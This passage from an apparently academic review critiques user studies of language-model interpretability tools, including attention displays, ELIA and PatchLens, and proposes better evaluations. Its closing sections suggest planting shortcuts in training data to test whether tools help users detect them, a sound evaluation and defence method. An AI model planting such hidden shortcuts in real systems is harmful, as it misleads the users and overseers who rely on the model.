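The experts gave bars low marks even though people read length, like the line heights in LSTMVis, more accurately than colour. But Carvallo and colleagues measured the experts' preferences, not how accurately they read the weights. Someone reading an abstract may not need precise weights and may find a row of bars under the text annoying.

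The results of a workload questionnaire roughly agreed. Average mental demand, out of 100, was 37 with background colour, 46 with plain text and 49 with the other two displays. Frustration was lowest with plain text, at 28, and highest with bars, at 49. One or two people could easily account for these gaps, because there were only five experts and most of the standard deviations were over 20. The helpfulness ratings call for the same caution, because a test that treats 1,000 ratings from five people as independent will make the differences look more certain than they are.

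Carvallo and colleagues conclude that the experts generally didn't find attention weights helpful. That is a fair conclusion about their display, but the result has at least three possible explanations. The display averaged all the heads in the last layer, which can hide strong patterns in individual heads, and by that layer each hidden state has already mixed information from many words. The averaging may therefore have removed something useful, or the weights may never have contained anything useful. The experts may also have had little need of an explanation, because the predicted type was nearly always right and was already on the screen.

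The study could have distinguished between some of these explanations. Showing a single well-chosen head, or each word's contribution instead of its attention weight, would have tested the effect of averaging. Random highlighting would have shown whether the 2.58 rating reflected anything in the weights. The researchers recorded how the experts classified every article, but the paper doesn't report whether highlighting made them more accurate. Ratings can be a poor guide to that, since people may not prefer the displays that help them most.

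### Questions with right answers

Singh and colleagues also gave their 11 students a task with a right answer: choosing the more accurate of two models. (The summary by Belinkov and Glass suggests that the students chose between methods, but the survey asked about models.) The researchers made a weaker copy of their film-review model by shuffling a quarter of its weights, which lowered its accuracy from 85.8% to 79.8%. For each question, the students saw how both models had handled two reviews. Each model was right about a different review, so the students had to use the pictures rather than count correct predictions.

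On film reviews, the students did better than guessing only with the new method and the earlier method it was based on, and those two did not differ significantly. On photographs, they did better than guessing only with the new method, but its lead over the others could have been due to chance (p-values from 0.07 to 0.15). Each result comes from 33 answers, three from each student.

This was a much better test than the trust ranking, because a picture could help only if it contained information about the model. But it didn't test whether the pictures highlighted the right words. A model with shuffled weights might produce messier pictures, and students could choose correctly just by preferring the tidier ones. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlights punctuation whenever the model is wrong, would do very well on a test like this.

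In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) measured how well people could tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with different amounts of help from a classifier. Highlighting the words the classifier relied on, without giving its answer, improved people's accuracy only slightly. Giving them the answer improved it by more than 20% in relative terms. This fits the ratings from the medical experts, who also found the model's prediction far more useful than the highlighting.

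A better score does not prove that a visualisation helped, because people who receive both an answer and an explanation may improve only by copying the answer. A fair test has to compare them with people who receive the answer alone and include cases where the answer is wrong. In those cases, a good explanation should help people reject the answer, and a persuasive bad one will make them more likely to accept it.

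Expertise may not protect people from misleading visualisations. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists using two popular interpretability tools and ran a wider survey of 197. They found that the data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and that few could accurately describe what the visualisations showed. The tools explained models of tabular data, so the results may not transfer directly to language models, but they are still a good reason to be careful with expert praise for AttentionViz and similar tools.

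#### Understanding after using ELIA

Two studies from 2026 tested what people understood after using newer tools. ELIA is a web application that combines heatmaps of the input, a map of the tasks a model can perform, and graphs of learned features. Another language model explains each picture in plain language. Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, tested it on 18 computer science undergraduates, who rated the three pages and answered three multiple-choice questions about each.

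The students rated the heatmap page lowest, with a median of 3 out of 5 for ease of use. Novices got 95% of the questions right, intermediate users 98% and experts 100%, but the correlation between experience and score was not significant. Eidt and Feldhus concluded that the tool had reduced the barriers to understanding for less experienced users.

The results don't support much of this. A score of 95% on nine questions means the average novice got about half a question wrong, so the test was too easy to reveal differences between the groups. With 18 people, a correlation would have to be about 0.47 to reach significance, and the observed value was 0.30. No group answered the questions without ELIA or without the written explanations, so the study can't show what either contributed. Students also often asked the researcher in the room for context, which may have helped their scores as much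 as the tool did.

The written explanations contain mistakes as well. Eidt and Feldhus built an automatic check that compares each claim in an explanation with the data behind the picture. For the heatmaps, 23 of 204 claims failed. This offers a ready-made test of the users, because the researchers could have given students some explanations with errors in them and counted how many they noticed. (A claim that passes agrees with the heatmap, but the heatmap could itself be wrong about the model.)

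#### PatchLens and the limits of a quiz

PatchLens lets people without a technical background intervene on a model. It displays a grid of words, one for each layer and position, made with the logit lens. Users can drag a hidden state from one prompt into another and see how the prediction changes. In one example, moving a state from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into a prompt about the Colosseum changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

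*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop, held before the tool was built, in which philosophy students used the logit lens in a programming notebook. One student wanted to know whether gender stereotypes appear in the middle layers, and gave the model the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". "Steward" ranked highly at several positions in earlier layers, but the last layer predicted "co", presumably the start of "copilot". Vig had made a similar discovery with a BertViz picture of "She" and "nurse". The student was unsure how to draw a general conclusion about the model from this example, and others also found it easier to write single prompts than to design experiments.

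For the main study, the researchers recruited 61 people with no formal background in AI. They assigned 32 to PatchLens and 29 to Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to how transformers work. Everyone then answered 13 multiple-choice questions and rated how well they could explain the topics.

| Measure | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
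| Self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Median mental demand, out of 10 | 7 | 8 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |

The 95% confidence interval for the difference in correct answers runs from 2.78 fewer with PatchLens to 0.34 more. The study could reliably detect only differences of at least 2.2 questions, and Lincroft and colleagues rightly call the comparison inconclusive. One question used the term "weights", which Transformer Explainer teaches but PatchLens doesn't. Leaving that question out reduced the gap to 0.91 questions.

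The self-ratings are more worrying because people who used PatchLens scored somewhat lower than those who used Transformer Explainer but rated their understanding about as highly. PatchLens users' self-ratings were higher than their scores on six of nine topics, compared with one of nine for Transformer Explainer users. The researchers didn't test these differences for significance, and a five-point rating is hard to compare with a percentage. But if the differences are real, a study that used only self-ratings would have slightly favoured PatchLens, even though its users scored lower.

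PatchLens did get people to experiment. Twelve people wrote factual prompts like those in the tutorial, and 14 made up their own patterns of sums. That is an advantage for a tool that people will use to test ideas. But the quiz did not test whether they drew the right conclusions from those experiments. It asked about general facts, such as that a language model predicts one token at a time, so someone could answer every question correctly and still misread the grid.

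Lincroft and colleagues also describe an experiment by Zhao and colleagues that shows why a group without any tool is useful. People used interactive pages, used static PDF versions of them, or had no tutorial, and then answered questions. Scores on questions about language models fell in all the groups. If the researchers had tested only the interactive group, they would probably have blamed the interactive pages for the drop.

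### A study that a misleading tool would fail

A better study would ask people to predict what the model will do and then run the model to see whether they were right. For instance, researchers might tell participants that a model writes "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" and ask whether it would still do so if "keys" became "key". This avoids the problem of having no known correct explanation to compare answers with, because researchers can check a prediction without knowing why the model wrote "are".

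The researchers could divide the participants into three groups. The first would see only the text and the model's prediction. The second would also see the tool's real pictures, and the third would instead see equally convincing false ones, such as the weights of an unrelated head with similarly sharp lines. Pictures from a random network might be too easy to spot. It would be better to tell participants about the false pictures afterwards, because a warning would make them more suspicious than ordinary users. Everyone would also say how confident they were in each answer.

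The choice of sentences matters a great deal. If the model follows English grammar, people can predict its behaviour without looking at the picture. At least half the questions should therefore come from cases where the model does something unexpected, such as a model that writes "are" after any phrase containing "to the". Researchers can find such cases by testing many sentences, or create them by planting a shortcut in the training data. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

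| Group | Correct on expected behaviour | Correct on unexpected behaviour | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 85% | 30% | 60% |
| Real pictures | 86% | 65% | 75% |
| False pictures | 85% | 28% | 74% |

In this example, the real pictures are useful because they more than double the number of correct predictions about unexpected behaviour. But people are just as confident with the false pictures, so they wouldn't notice if the tool failed on a new model. If the real pictures had scored 31% with the same confidence, the tool would be making people more confident without improving their predictions of the model. Both results would look like successes in a study that collected only ratings of trust.

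For tools that show attention heads, the questions could be about interventions. Participants might look at pictures of six GPT-2 heads and rank them by how much the prediction would change if a researcher replaced each head's attention weights with those from another prompt. The effects that Vig and colleagues measured for gender bias would make a hard test, because the head with the largest effect doesn't link the pronoun to either person.

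Such a study needs many more participants than most of the studies described here had. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 75%, it needs about 150 independent answers in each group. Answers from the same person, or about the same sentence, are not independent, so it actually needs more answers, from many people and about many sentences. Experts are hard to recruit in such numbers, and the DECODE study had only three. But if each expert answers some questions with real pictures, some with false ones and some with none, a few dozen experts could be enough to detect a large effect.

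Finally, researchers should measure whether the tool helps people find faults in a model. They could prepare ten copies of a model, plant a shortcut in five of them, and give users an hour with the tool to decide which ones have it. A second group would have the same hour but could only type in prompts and read the model's output. This comparison is important because simple methods often work very well, as counting the labels would have in the RNNVis case study.

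The researchers would also need to count false alarms. Suppose both groups find four of the five planted shortcuts, but the group with the tool also reports shortcuts in four of the five clean models, while the other group reports them in only one. The tool has made its users worse at telling models with shortcuts from clean ones, because they see a suspicious pattern in almost every model. A study that counted only the planted shortcuts people found would score the two groups equally.
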